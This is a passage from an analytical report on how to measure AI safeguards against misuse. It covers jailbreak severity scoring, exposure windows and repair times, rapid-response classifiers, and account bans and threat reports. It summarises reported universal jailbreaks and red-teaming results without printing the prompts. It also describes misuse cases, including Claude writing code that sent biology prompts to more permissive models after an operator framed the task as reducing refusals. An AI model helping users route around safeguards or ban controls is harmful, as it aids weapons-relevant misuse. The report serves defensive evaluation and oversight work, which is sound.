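The claim about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has better support. According to CNAS, the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in April 2026, within six hours of starting to test the model. The institute is a government body, so the claim doesn't depend on the word of the developer or of someone seeking publicity. The finding contradicts any claim that GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreak, but the six hours an expert team took is weak evidence of how long a novice would need.

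AI Frontiers reports a later universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, but mentions no independent reproduction. Rich Barton-Cooper, one of the article's two writers, says he sent xAI a report of a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with screenshots of several harmful answers, including guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, so xAI neither confirmed nor disputed the finding.

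The public record is a poor guide to which models have weaker safeguards. There is good evidence of a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 because an expert team tested the model and the result became public, while the one reported for the xAI model is unconfirmed because its developer didn't respond.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard by which security teams rate flaws in software. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: informational (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). A rating starts from scores on the four axes behind Anthropic's statement that it had found no critical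 jailbreak of Fable 5.1:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to tell which answers are right.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
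- **Ease of weaponization** is how little work and skill with language models an attacker needs to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

The last two axes separate questions that are easy to confuse. One of Schneier's readers doubted that Pliny's claim meant much, because few users have the same experience and tools. That argument is good while only the jailbreaker has the method. If the method is public and works when someone else copies it, the skill needed to invent it no longer limits who can use it.

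The scores on the four axes add up to a total that determines the level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the factor were three, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1. Adding scores makes sense on such a scale if each extra point multiplies the risk by roughly the same amount. A jailbreak that scores 0 for capability gain is CJS-0 regardless of its total, because a technique that gives attackers nothing new adds no risk even when it is broad, easy and public.

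Reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, if no repair is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another finding.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of the company's examples. A public prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a simple database attack taken from common tutorials is rated CJS-0. Another of Anthropic's examples concerns Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated highly on capability gain. If the model did the same today, capability gain would be 0 and the rating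 would be CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

By the same reasoning, Amazon's finding would apparently be a CJS-0, the lowest category, even though it led to export controls, because every model Anthropic tested could produce the one exploit demonstration. This doesn't prove that the government overreacted. The comparison with weaker models covered only the reported examples, and officials may have worried about what else the technique could do. A published score would at least have made clear that the dispute was about whether the technique could do more than those examples showed.

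Measuring a jailbreak against what is already available can miss the risk that several models create together, though. Suppose five developers release models that can find the same dangerous class of flaw. Each can say that a jailbreak of its model adds nothing, because attackers could use one of the other four. Every jailbreak would score 0 for capability gain, even though attackers as a group had gained a great deal. Anthropic's approach is reasonable for deciding what to fix first, but it can't show whether the combined risk from all models is acceptable.

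Discoverability also makes the scale harder to use for judging safeguards. When a researcher posts a jailbreak they had kept confidential, its score goes up even though the classifiers haven't changed. That makes sense for triage, since more people can now use the method. But a safety case needs separate measures of how badly the safeguards failed and how many people know about the jailbreak, and a severity rating combines the two.

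CNAS proposes to rate a jailbreak's universality, the danger of what it unlocks, how widely others can obtain it, and its "depth", which is whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an autonomous task. The CJS scale doesn't rate depth separately. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bounty programme for AI jailbreaks, gives up to four points out of ten for the share of tested vendors and models that a method affects. A method that works on all of them gets four points, while one that works on one vendor of five and one model of ten gets 0.65, even if its answers are equally dangerous. This scoring is useful to someone who has to warn several developers, but it could rank a serious jailbreak of the most capable model below a milder one that works on every chatbot.

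### Who assigns the score

Anthropic currently rates jailbreaks of its own models. AI Frontiers welcomes the shared scale but objects to self-grading, because developers like to advertise that their models withstood attack and lose reputation when they admit a failure. People who report jailbreaks have the opposite incentive, since a more serious finding brings them more attention and sometimes more money.

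The rule against lowering a rating doesn't remove this problem, because it limits reviewers only after they have added up the scores, and most of the judgement goes into the scores themselves. Whether capability gain is scored 0 or 1 decides whether the other three axes count, and that score depends on which models and tools the reviewers choose for comparison. Reviewers also have to decide how much help from another model to allow, as Anthropic did with the four exploits in the Fable 5.1 test. The system card lists the four axes but gives no CJS level for any of the testers' findings.

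A developer could make its ratings checkable without revealing the technique by publishing the score on each axis, the models it used for comparison and the number of attempts. AI Frontiers also proposes letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule that expert only with its leadership's approval, and public statistics would include the number of times it did so. CNAS proposes that US government agencies reproduce the jailbreak and assess its severity themselves.

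### Days to the first public jailbreak

Journalists often report how many days a model lasted before someone jailbroke it, a number that is easy to understand and describes the deployed system. For Fable 5, the number depends almost entirely on what counts as a jailbreak. Pliny claimed a jailbreak within days. A confirmed bypass of one blocked behaviour had reached the government by the third day. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak when it announced the model's return on June 30.

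By then, however, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about three days. Researchers had continued to test it, but ordinary users couldn't attack it while it was switched off. A count of calendar days would credit the model with surviving 21 days. Analysts should count only the days it was available, and if no jailbreak has appeared, they should report "more than three days" rather than treat three as the final result.

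The amount of attention a model gets also affects how soon someone finds a jailbreak. Suppose each person who tries would need 5,000 days on average to find one, and success is equally likely on any day. The first success then comes after five days on average if 1,000 people are trying, and after 100 days if 50 are. A famous model can be jailbroken much sooner than an obscure one with identical safeguards. Comparing models requires an estimate of how many people tried to jailbreak each one and for how long, and nobody publishes that for attempts outside bounties.

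People publish successful jailbreaks but rarely failed attempts, and those who want to be first have a reason to post before checking carefully. If someone well known claims a jailbreak at almost every launch, the time to the first claim will be a few days for nearly every model, and will reflect that person's habits more than the safeguards. Requiring independent confirmation would remove false claims, but the time would then also depend on how quickly someone confirmed the jailbreak.

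The first jailbreak made public may not be the first one found. 0DIN says it already had 11 working jailbreaks of Fable 5 when a single one was in the news. It reports 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. 0DIN made these counts by its own standard of what works, and it also sells a tool for finding such weaknesses. The fall from 91 to 11 is consistent with Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, but the shutdown also cut 0DIN's testing short.

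Criminals have little reason to publish a jailbreak, because a public method soon stops working. Participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological-weapons bounties have signed agreements not to disclose what they find. Anthropic's agreement applies even after the company fixes the jailbreak, unless it consents to disclosure. Someone could therefore have a universal jailbreak for biology even if none has been published.

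How much silence proves depends on how likely a discovery is to become public. Suppose that within three months outsiders have a 90% chance of finding a universal jailbreak if the safeguards are weak and a 10% chance if they are strong. For someone who was 50% confident that the safeguards are strong, three months without a public jailbreak would then have these effects:

| Chance that a discovery becomes public | Likelihood ratio of silence | New confidence that the safeguards are strong |
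|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 9 | 90% |
| 80% | 3.3 | 77% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 52% |

A confirmed public universal jailbreak, by contrast, is nine times as likely with weak safeguards as with strong ones in all three cases, so it would lower the same person's confidence to 10%.

A lack of published jailbreaks can therefore be stronger evidence about one of a company's safeguards than about another. Anyone can join Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, and researchers may publish once they have coordinated the timing with the company. A jailbreak found there has a fair chance of becoming public. The chance is much lower in the biological-weapons programme, so outsiders can learn less about the biology classifiers than about the cyber ones from a year without a public jailbreak.

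## How long does a jailbreak stay usable, and how fast is it fixed?

Someone planning a weapon could use a universal jailbreak throughout the project if it worked for three months, but would get only a few answers if it worked for an hour. Developers expect some jailbreaks to get through, so their safeguard claims depend partly on fixing them quickly. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to find and fix jailbreaks promptly enough that they wouldn't meaningfully help anyone cause a catastrophe, but didn't specify a number of days. The relevant measure is the exposure window, which runs from when a working jailbreak first exists to when it stops working. Developers usually learn of a jailbreak some time after it first exists, so the repair times they report can be much shorter than the exposure window.

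### When the clock starts and stops

Suppose a jailbreak has this history (the dates are invented):

| Day | Event |
|---:|---|
| 0 | Someone first gets the jailbreak to work |
| 8 | That person sells it privately |
| 20 | Someone posts it online, and the developer sees the post |
| 21 | The developer confirms that it works |
| 22 | A retrained classifier blocks it in tests |
| 23 | The new classifier is running on every route to the model |
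| 30 | Testers finish trying variants, and none gets through |

The developer could truthfully report a repair time of one day, counting from confirmation until the classifier passed its tests, or three days, counting from the public post until the classifier was running everywhere. But the exposure window was 23 days, and the private buyer had the jailbreak for 15 of them. The tests that end on day 30 don't lengthen the window, because they show that it closed a week earlier. If a variant had gotten through, the window would still be open.

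Counting from confirmation also lets a developer leave a report unread for two weeks and still claim a one-day repair. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* recommends that software companies start the clock when a report comes in, not when staff meet to decide its priority. Stopping the clock when the developer's own app is fixed understates the delay if a cloud reseller gets the new classifier two weeks later, because attackers can use the reseller in the meantime. Switching the model off also stops attackers from using the jailbreak. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 nearly three weeks before the repaired version returned.

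Repair time and exposure window can differ greatly, even when both are reported accurately. In the contractors' API-key incident that The Next Web reported, the repair time was 90 minutes, but the exposure window was several weeks.

The date of first use is the hardest to establish. After confirming a jailbreak, a developer can search stored conversations for earlier examples. But if the developer keeps conversations for only 30 days, a jailbreak that people had used for two months would look 30 days old, and traffic with zero retention can't be searched at all. The earliest use the developer finds therefore gives only a minimum length for the window.

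### Anthropic's forecast as a metric

The share of days in Anthropic's 2025 forecast, one in five to ten or less, depends on how often highly effective public universal jailbreaks appear and how long each one stays usable. If their windows never overlap,

share of days with a jailbreak available = arrival rate × average exposure window.

One jailbreak a month, open for three days, gives 3/30, or 10%, which fits the forecast. If people had known each one privately for 20 days before disclosure, the window would be 23 days and the share about 77%. When jailbreaks appear at random times, some windows overlap, and the share of days with at least one available is

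1 − *e*^(−*λw*),

where *λ* is the arrival rate and *w* the average window. This gives 9.5% for the three-day window and 54% for the 23-day one, so the private period still increases the share more than fivefold.

Anthropic's forecast covers only jailbreaks that anyone could readily find by searching the internet, so neither 77% nor 54% would contradict it. Anthropic treats private jailbreaks as a separate, less likely threat. It argues that an attacker would have to find one well before bounty participants, other red-teamers and the people who post jailbreaks publicly do.

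A developer could test this argument by measuring how often people rediscover each other's methods. If a second bounty participant usually finds the same jailbreak within three days, a secret one probably won't last long, but if nobody finds it again for six months, an attacker could have it to themselves for about that long. Anthropic already has much of the data for this test. According to its February 2026 risk report, the bounty had averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025, all using a version of the model on which the company can monitor their attempts. Counting submissions alone would miss some rediscoveries, because Anthropic pays for novel jailbreaks and a participant who suspects a duplicate has little reason to report it.

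The average window in the formula has to be a mean rather than a median. Suppose one jailbreak appears each month for a year, and the developer fixes eleven of them in two days each but needs 90 days for the twelfth. Using the median of two days would give an estimate that a jailbreak was available about 7% of the time. If three of the short windows fall within the long one, at least one jailbreak was available on 106 days, or 29% of the year.

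Anthropic said in 2025 that it could often fix a jailbreak in one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, but that a sophisticated attack on a fundamental weakness might require new defences and take weeks to months. If each fix took ten days, roughly four to seven public jailbreaks would use up the forecast's 36 to 73 days a year. A single deep flaw that stayed open for 60 days would exceed the lower limit and use most of the upper one.

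The published evidence since then is Anthropic's statement in February 2026 that it knew of no public jailbreak of this kind since May 2025. By the rule of three, nine months without one are consistent with a rate of up to one every three months. At that rate, a jailbreak would be available on about 3% of days if each stayed open for three days, and on about 11% if each stayed open for ten. Both figures fit the forecast. However, the statement depends on Anthropic's judgement of what counts as highly effective, and because it reported no public jailbreak, there was no public repair to time.

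Under broader definitions, new jailbreaks appear much more often. SC Media reports that at least three groups claimed to have jailbroken OpenAI's GPT-5 within a day of its release, after about 5,000 hours of red-teaming. One group had obtained instructions for a Molotov cocktail, which is much less serious than finding a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. An AI Frontiers article describes more worrying research by one of its writers, which found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. If a model has a hundred working jailbreaks, fixing ten still leaves at least one available every day, so the result by the forecast's measure doesn't change.

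### How fast a classifier can learn a new jailbreak

Anthropic's method of retraining a classifier on variations of a known jailbreak comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block whole classes of them after seeing a few examples, because nobody had built a defence that stopped them all in advance. A language model writes variations of the jailbreak for other harmful requests, and the classifier is trained on these along with harmless prompts.

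The researchers tested this with six jailbreak strategies against three language models, generating 1,000 variations for each strategy. For testing, they set aside more attacks of the same kind and attacks that used a modified version of each strategy. After the classifier's training had used one real example of each strategy, attacks of the same kind succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and modified attacks less than 1/15 as often. The generated variations contributed much of the improvement. Across both kinds of attack, the average success rate was about 12% when the classifier trained only on copies of the observed examples, and about 1.3% when it trained on the full set of variations.

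If half of all attempts originally succeeded, an attacker would need an average of 480 attempts to get one answer after the 240-fold reduction for the original kind of attack, but only 30 after the 15-fold reduction for modified attacks. A developer that retested only the reported jailbreak would therefore overestimate the repair. In another method from the same study, a language model wrote text patterns for a filter. After one example, this method cut the success rate of the original kind of attack more than 15-fold, but it lost much more of its effect on modified attacks than the first method did.

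Real attackers may do better than these modified attacks suggest, because the researchers didn't design the modifications to beat the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that people who know how the repair method works may be able to design attacks that get around it. They also assume that the developer can detect successful jailbreaks by analysing the model's answers afterwards. Anthropic has since given less priority to offline monitoring for weapons misuse, which could have detected them, so it depends more on people reporting jailbreaks.

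In Anthropic's own test, the method cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53% but also produced more false alarms. The test used about 16,000 red-teaming prompts collected by Sharma and colleagues. Human red-teamers wrote the later attacks, so the test is more realistic than one with modifications chosen by researchers. But they were attacking the old classifiers, so the test doesn't show how long the new one would stay effective once people started attacking it.

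Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours. Deployment could add days. In a three-day repair, the first two steps would take less than 4% of the time, so a developer that wants to shorten its repairs should look first at how it confirms reports and deploys changes.

Fixing a jailbreak quickly also leaves less time to test the fix. Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before making significant changes to its classifiers. The bounty may reveal that a fix has introduced a new weakness, but the old classifiers stay in use while it runs.

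Automated red-teaming could let developers test a repair against variants of a jailbreak much faster. In October 2026, Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with its biological-weapons bounties, using eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of question and classifier. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

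If attackers built a comparable system, new jailbreaks would also arrive more often. If a new public jailbreak appeared every two days on average and each stayed usable for three days, at least one would be available on about 78% of days. This is a pessimistic case. The comparison was made question by question, so it doesn't show that the system found a universal jailbreak every two days. An outsider running thousands of blocked requests would also risk losing their accounts.

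Other jailbreaks may also remain after a developer fixes every one it knows about. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the universal cyber jailbreaks that the AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.6 before launch, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar methods.

When jailbreaks are rare, a developer has few repairs to time. Clymer and colleagues suggest getting more information from each jailbreak a red-teamer finds by editing it into several versions and giving each to a different red-teamer. The developer then counts how many harmful answers each red-teamer gets before the repairs stop them. This gives a less variable estimate than a single case, though versions of one jailbreak will tend to be similarly easy or hard to fix.

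### When a month is fast enough

How quickly a developer needs to act depends on how long the harm takes to occur. Clymer and colleagues support their hypothetical developer's one-month grace period with a simulation of a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards.

Each run of the simulation spreads misuse attempts randomly over time. Safeguards slow everyone's progress until a chosen day, when a universal jailbreak appears and the model begins to behave as if it had no safeguards. For each person already at work, the simulation calculates how long they would have needed with an unguarded model to reach their current chance of success, then continues from that point at the unguarded pace. It weights each day's added chance of success by the probability that the person has persisted that long. The researchers average many runs to see how the risk changes.

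With the example settings, the risk starts rising soon after the jailbreak appears but takes three months to cross the threshold, because most people still need a long time to finish. A developer that responds within a month would therefore be in time. If it couldn't repair the safeguards, it could restrict access to the model.

The month begins only when the developer notices the problem, however, while the three months begin when the jailbreak appears. The developer therefore needs

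*u* + *f* < *g*,

where *u* is the time the jailbreak goes unnoticed, *f* is the time from noticing it to fixing it, and *g* is the time it takes to push the risk over the threshold. If *g* is three months and *f* is one, the developer has less than two months to notice. A private jailbreak that lasts longer than that breaks the argument even if every repair takes exactly as long as promised.

The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt misuse or when they start. A public jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and the risk would then cross the threshold sooner.

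A repair also can't take back answers people already have. In the example safety case, experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. At that rate, a jailbreak provides nine answers in three days, 30 in ten days and 90 in a month. Ninety could be enough for the main weapons pathway, which Anthropic expects to require dozens. Someone who saved answers for later could collect all 90 in a weekend. The safe repair time would then depend on how fast people can collect answers, even if building the weapon took many months.

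Anthropic considers a similar possibility, in which someone gets a detailed plan in one session and carries it out without further help. It expects continuing advice to help attackers far more, but says it doesn't have a confident view. Its expectation is plausible if the work keeps raising problems that nobody could have asked about in advance.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a one-month grace period is too long for harms that take days. Their hypothetical developer updates its models every 24 hours, but even that would be too slow for a jailbreak that lets someone break into a company's network in an afternoon. Peng and colleagues warn against relying on rapid response alone when a single answer could cause substantial harm. In these cases, the safeguards have to stop the first attempts, or the developer has to limit who can use the dangerous capability.

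### What software patches can teach

Repair times are much better documented for software vulnerabilities than for jailbreaks. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes reports to software vendors, gives vendors 120 days to fix a vulnerability and publishes the dates. *SoK* (2026), a study of language models in vulnerability research, examined 1,417 of the initiative's advisories and found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. These medians are close to the deadline, so the deadline probably influences when vendors finish. Google's Chrome browser does not show this pattern. Its median for outside reports fell from 50 days in 2020–2023 to between 36 and 45 days in 2026, and reports that named an AI system as the finder took 16 to 26 days.

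Anthropic's one to ten days is much shorter than the software figures, but it is the company's estimate of what it can often do, while the software figures record what vendors did. The repairs also differ. A software patch normally removes the flaw, but only on computers where someone installs it. A developer can switch on a new classifier for all its users at once, but it may recognise only the known jailbreak and its close variants. As CNAS explains, classifiers learn an approximate boundary from examples, and no model generalises perfectly from them. A jailbreak's repair time is therefore comparable to a patch time only if the repair also stops variants.

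Data on attacks show that measuring from disclosure can miss the most dangerous period. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) finds that the median exploited vulnerability of 2025 was already being exploited by the time it was disclosed, and describes the time between disclosure and attack as collapsing. *SoK* disagrees about the trend, reporting a median delay of two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026 among vulnerabilities that appeared on a list of exploited flaws within 90 days of their public record. The two studies use different data and starting points, but both suggest that defenders have very little time after a flaw becomes public. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that disclosing a vulnerability and releasing a patch each increase attacks in the short run. Posting a jailbreak could have the same effect, since it shows attackers what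 to try as well as showing the developer what to fix.

Repair statistics can also look too good because they leave out unfinished cases. The Zero Day Initiative medians include only vulnerabilities that vendors had fixed, and *SoK* notes that most vulnerabilities reported in bulk remain unfixed. Suppose a developer receives ten jailbreak reports, fixes six in three days each, and leaves four open. Its median over completed repairs is three days, however long the other four jailbreaks stay usable.

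*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* avoids a similar problem in its attack data by observing every vulnerability for the same number of days after publication. A developer could do the same by taking all the jailbreaks it learned of at least seven days ago and reporting the share it fixed within seven days. In the example, that share is 60%, with the four open cases counted as not fixed.

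For jailbreaks, outsiders don't yet have the dates to calculate such a share. AI Frontiers says that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks, and that the public can't see how quickly developers respond to misuse risks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability disclosure programmes or have no such programme. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, finds that developers set their own repair timelines and don't guarantee to act on a finding. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, and its disclosure date is known, but no repair date is.

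Google has said that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". The AI Frontiers article disputes this, citing methods that block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Evidence from Peng and colleagues supports the article's view for known classes, and a quick repair is worth having even if the underlying weakness takes years to solve.

One proposal is an independent clearing house that would receive jailbreak reports, notify every affected developer, and give them a limited time to make repairs before disclosure. It would also publish how often jailbreaks appear, how severe they are, and how long each model's developer takes to fix them. CERT/CC has played this role for software since 1988, and a tool called FLARE-AI began sending it reports of AI flaws in July 2026. Repair times would be comparable only if developers all reported the same dates: the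 earliest known use, the first report, and the day the repair was running on every route to the model. They would also have to report whether variants still worked.

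## What do account bans and threat reports show?

A ban stops only one account, and its owner may open another, whereas repairing a classifier stops everyone who relies on a particular jailbreak. Developers publish the number of accounts they ban, as well as threat reports about selected operations. To judge what bans add to a safeguard claim, outsiders would need to know how many harmful answers people get before they are banned and how long they take to regain access.

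### Ban totals

Anthropic publishes ban totals every six months on its Transparency Hub web page. The table combines the February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions. The latest appeal figures come from a Chinese news article about the page, *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (ASI 启示录, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned on appeal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
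| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

The number of accounts Anthropic banned fell by more than a third, then grew more than sixteenfold in a year. More people may have broken the rules, Anthropic may have gotten better at finding them, or the same people may have opened more accounts each.

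Anthropic may also have begun counting more types of ban. In 2025, the page gave violations of the Usage Policy as the reason for bans. Since January 2026, it has also listed violations of the terms of service and the Supported Region Policy, which bars people in countries such as China and Russia from using Claude. Anthropic may only have described the old count more fully. Either way, the new wording doesn't explain the nearly eightfold rise that followed, because the July edition lists the same policies.

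A fall in bans is as ambiguous as a fall in flagged requests. It can also mean that the company is blocking more fraudulent sign-ups, which leaves fewer accounts to ban.

A developer could separate some of these explanations by running its current detectors on a sample of earlier traffic. If they flagged at least as large a share of accounts in that sample as in current traffic, improved detection would be a more likely explanation for the rise in bans than increased misuse. The developer would need to keep a sample of past traffic to do this.

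Bans for serious misuse are probably a tiny share of all account bans. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. This set may not include every such ban, but even ten times as many would be less than 1% of all bans in the second half of 2025 alone. So bans for cyber misuse could double without visibly changing the total.

A breakdown of bans by policy would help, but it could also mislead. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts of two researchers who had used Claude to study or redesign toxins with possible uses as weapons. Anthropic banned them because they were in unsupported regions, so the breakdown might not list either ban under biology.

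Appeals provide some evidence about wrongful bans. In the first half of 2026, users appealed about 3.5% of bans and won about 10.5% of those appeals, compared with about 3% in the previous half-year. Most appeals would fail if most of the people appealing had broken the rules, but ASI 启示录 takes the low success rate to mean that appealing is nearly pointless. The company reversed 42,000 bans on appeal, about 0.37% of the total. The true error rate is higher if some wrongly banned users never appealed or lost their appeals. Appeals don't measure recall, because someone the company failed to ban has nothing to appeal.

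### Three biological cases

Threat reports describe the activity that led to some of the bans. According to *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic gets its leads from detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who the user was. They then ban the accounts and pass on what they learned to the people who build the safeguards.

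Anthropic selected the cases in its September 2026 report, so their number doesn't show how common misuse is. Adding up the cases in several companies' reports wouldn't show this either, because some operations would appear more than once. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft described an attack on hotel guests' Wi-Fi. Anthropic describes the same attack as part of a campaign by a group it links to Russian espionage.

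The report includes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development, though Anthropic doesn't assert that any of the researchers intended harm. One began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya. The classifier stopped every exchange about the application, but a link to a military institute led Anthropic to investigate. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it.

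Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the platform's operator regained access within days and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. Claude wrote much of the code that sent biology prompts to more permissive models, because the operator had presented the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. It also helped edit material from the chikungunya research, which described the changes to the virus as losses of function.

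In the same month, Anthropic discovered a researcher who was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The company doesn't explain how it found this person. Over several weeks, the researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, which helped design studies, analyse data and prioritise experiments. The researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models blocked such work. Anthropic estimates that the help was limited and mostly clerical.

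Another account was a relay through which a reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Investigators found that it logged in from the same internet addresses as a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. The customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them used Claude Opus 5 to write a complete grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, and Anthropic's classifiers did not block the work. But the company notes that the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's defences against the immune system.

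Each case shows that the developer detected misuse, but also that some safeguards failed to act when they should have. In the chikungunya case, the classifier worked, but the regional controls failed and the ban was effective for only a few days. In the bird flu case, the classifiers kept the researcher on weaker models, but nobody acted on the account for weeks. A developer that caught 50 operations after each had run for a month would have more cases to publish than one that stopped all 50 on the first day. Reports would be easier to interpret if they listed which safeguards missed the activity in each case and for how long.

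Threat reports would also be more useful if they gave the source of each lead. Anthropic first identified a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. If a growing share of a developer's cases came from outsiders, its own detection might be getting worse. But outsiders mostly find operations that publish something, so this measure would be of little use in judging how well a developer detects private work on a weapon.

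### Why conversations are hard to sample

Social media companies have a better measure than the number of posts they remove. Meta and YouTube, for example, estimate prevalence, the share of all views that showed prohibited content, by having reviewers check a random sample of views. If reviewers found 20 violations in 10,000 sampled views, estimated prevalence would be 0.2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.12% to 0.31%. If the company's filters got worse, more prohibited posts would reach viewers and prevalence would rise, whether removals went up or down.

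Counting views makes sense for a violent video because the harm grows with the number of people who see it, but an answer that helps with a weapon may be read only by the person who asked for it. A prevalence of one harmful exchange in ten million could mean that a hundred curious people each got one answer, or that one person got a hundred. Measuring such a low rate would also take an enormous sample, as the earlier calculations for random review showed.

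A harmful conversation may look ordinary when read by itself, unlike a post, which reviewers can usually judge that way. A China-based company used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 of these profiles exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. According to Anthropic, the instructions to Claude read like those of a normal role-play or companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the apps made money. A careful reviewer who read thousands of these messages at random might have labelled nearly all of them harmless.

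Influence operations are easier to assess afterwards because their output becomes public, whereas most weapons research leaves no comparable public trace. Anthropic rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far content spreads. A French advertising agency's network published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, but Anthropic put it only in Category Two because it found no evidence that the material had spread beyond the network. The number of articles alone would have made the operation look much more successful than it was.

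Anthropic has also tried something closer to a prevalence study. It reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had harmful uses. The fixed period and population make this more informative than a set of selected cases. But the review could include only activity that Anthropic had connected to those institutions, so it would miss researchers who hid the connection well.

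Anthropic said in 2025 that it monitors traffic partly to understand how prevalent particular harms are, but the January 2026 edition of its Transparency Hub gives only counts. The Digital Services Act also requires the company to report on its moderation, but only for the parts of Claude.ai that the law covers. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) notes that the official templates are "not always suitable" for such a service.

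### How much time a ban costs an attacker

Four measures would show more directly what bans contribute to the safeguard claim:

- the number of harmful requests that the model answers before the ban;
- the time from a user's first harmful request to the ban;
- the share of banned users who return;
- the time it takes to get a new working account.

Suppose a project needs 60 harmful answers, each account lasts for five, and a new account takes two hours to set up. The attacker needs 12 accounts, so bans add 24 hours to the project (or 22 if the attacker already had the first account). In general, the time spent on accounts is

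(*n* / *k*) × *h*,

where *n* is the number of answers needed, *k* the number an account provides before its ban, and *h* the hours each account takes to set up. If *n*/*k* isn't a whole number, it has to be rounded up. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the result depends on each:

| Situation | Accounts needed | Hours spent on accounts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original example | 12 | 24 |
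| Bans come after one answer instead of five | 60 | 120 |
| Identity checks raise the cost to 20 hours per account | 12 | 240 |
| The attacker buys accounts, at ten minutes each | 12 | 2 |
| The developer never detects the requests | 1 | 2 |

A 24-hour delay is a small obstacle to a project that lasts months. Stricter identity checks could make it a large one, but only if the attacker can't buy accounts from somebody who has already passed the checks. The last row shows why a developer can't treat bans as an independent safeguard. If bans depend on alarms from the same classifiers that miss a harmful request, one jailbreak can evade both the classifiers and the bans. Bans based on other evidence, such as stolen payment cards or shared internet addresses, may still work.

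Developers need to measure both the time before a ban and the number of answers the user received in that time because, as with jailbreak repairs, a delay matters more when someone collects answers quickly. The orthopoxvirus application took an hour to write, so a ban the next morning would have come too late to affect it. The average time to a ban also leaves out users the developer never caught. It could fall from ten days to two because detection got faster, or because the developer stopped finding the more careful users, who used to take longest to catch.

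The share of banned users who return is hard to measure for a similar reason, because a developer sees only those it recognises. It could estimate the rest by banning test accounts and asking the testers to come back under new identities. If the developer recognised 12 of 20 testers and 300 real users, it would estimate that about 500 users had returned in total. With so few testers, anything from about 370 to 830 would be plausible. The estimate would also be too low if real users hide better than the testers.

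### Testing bans separately

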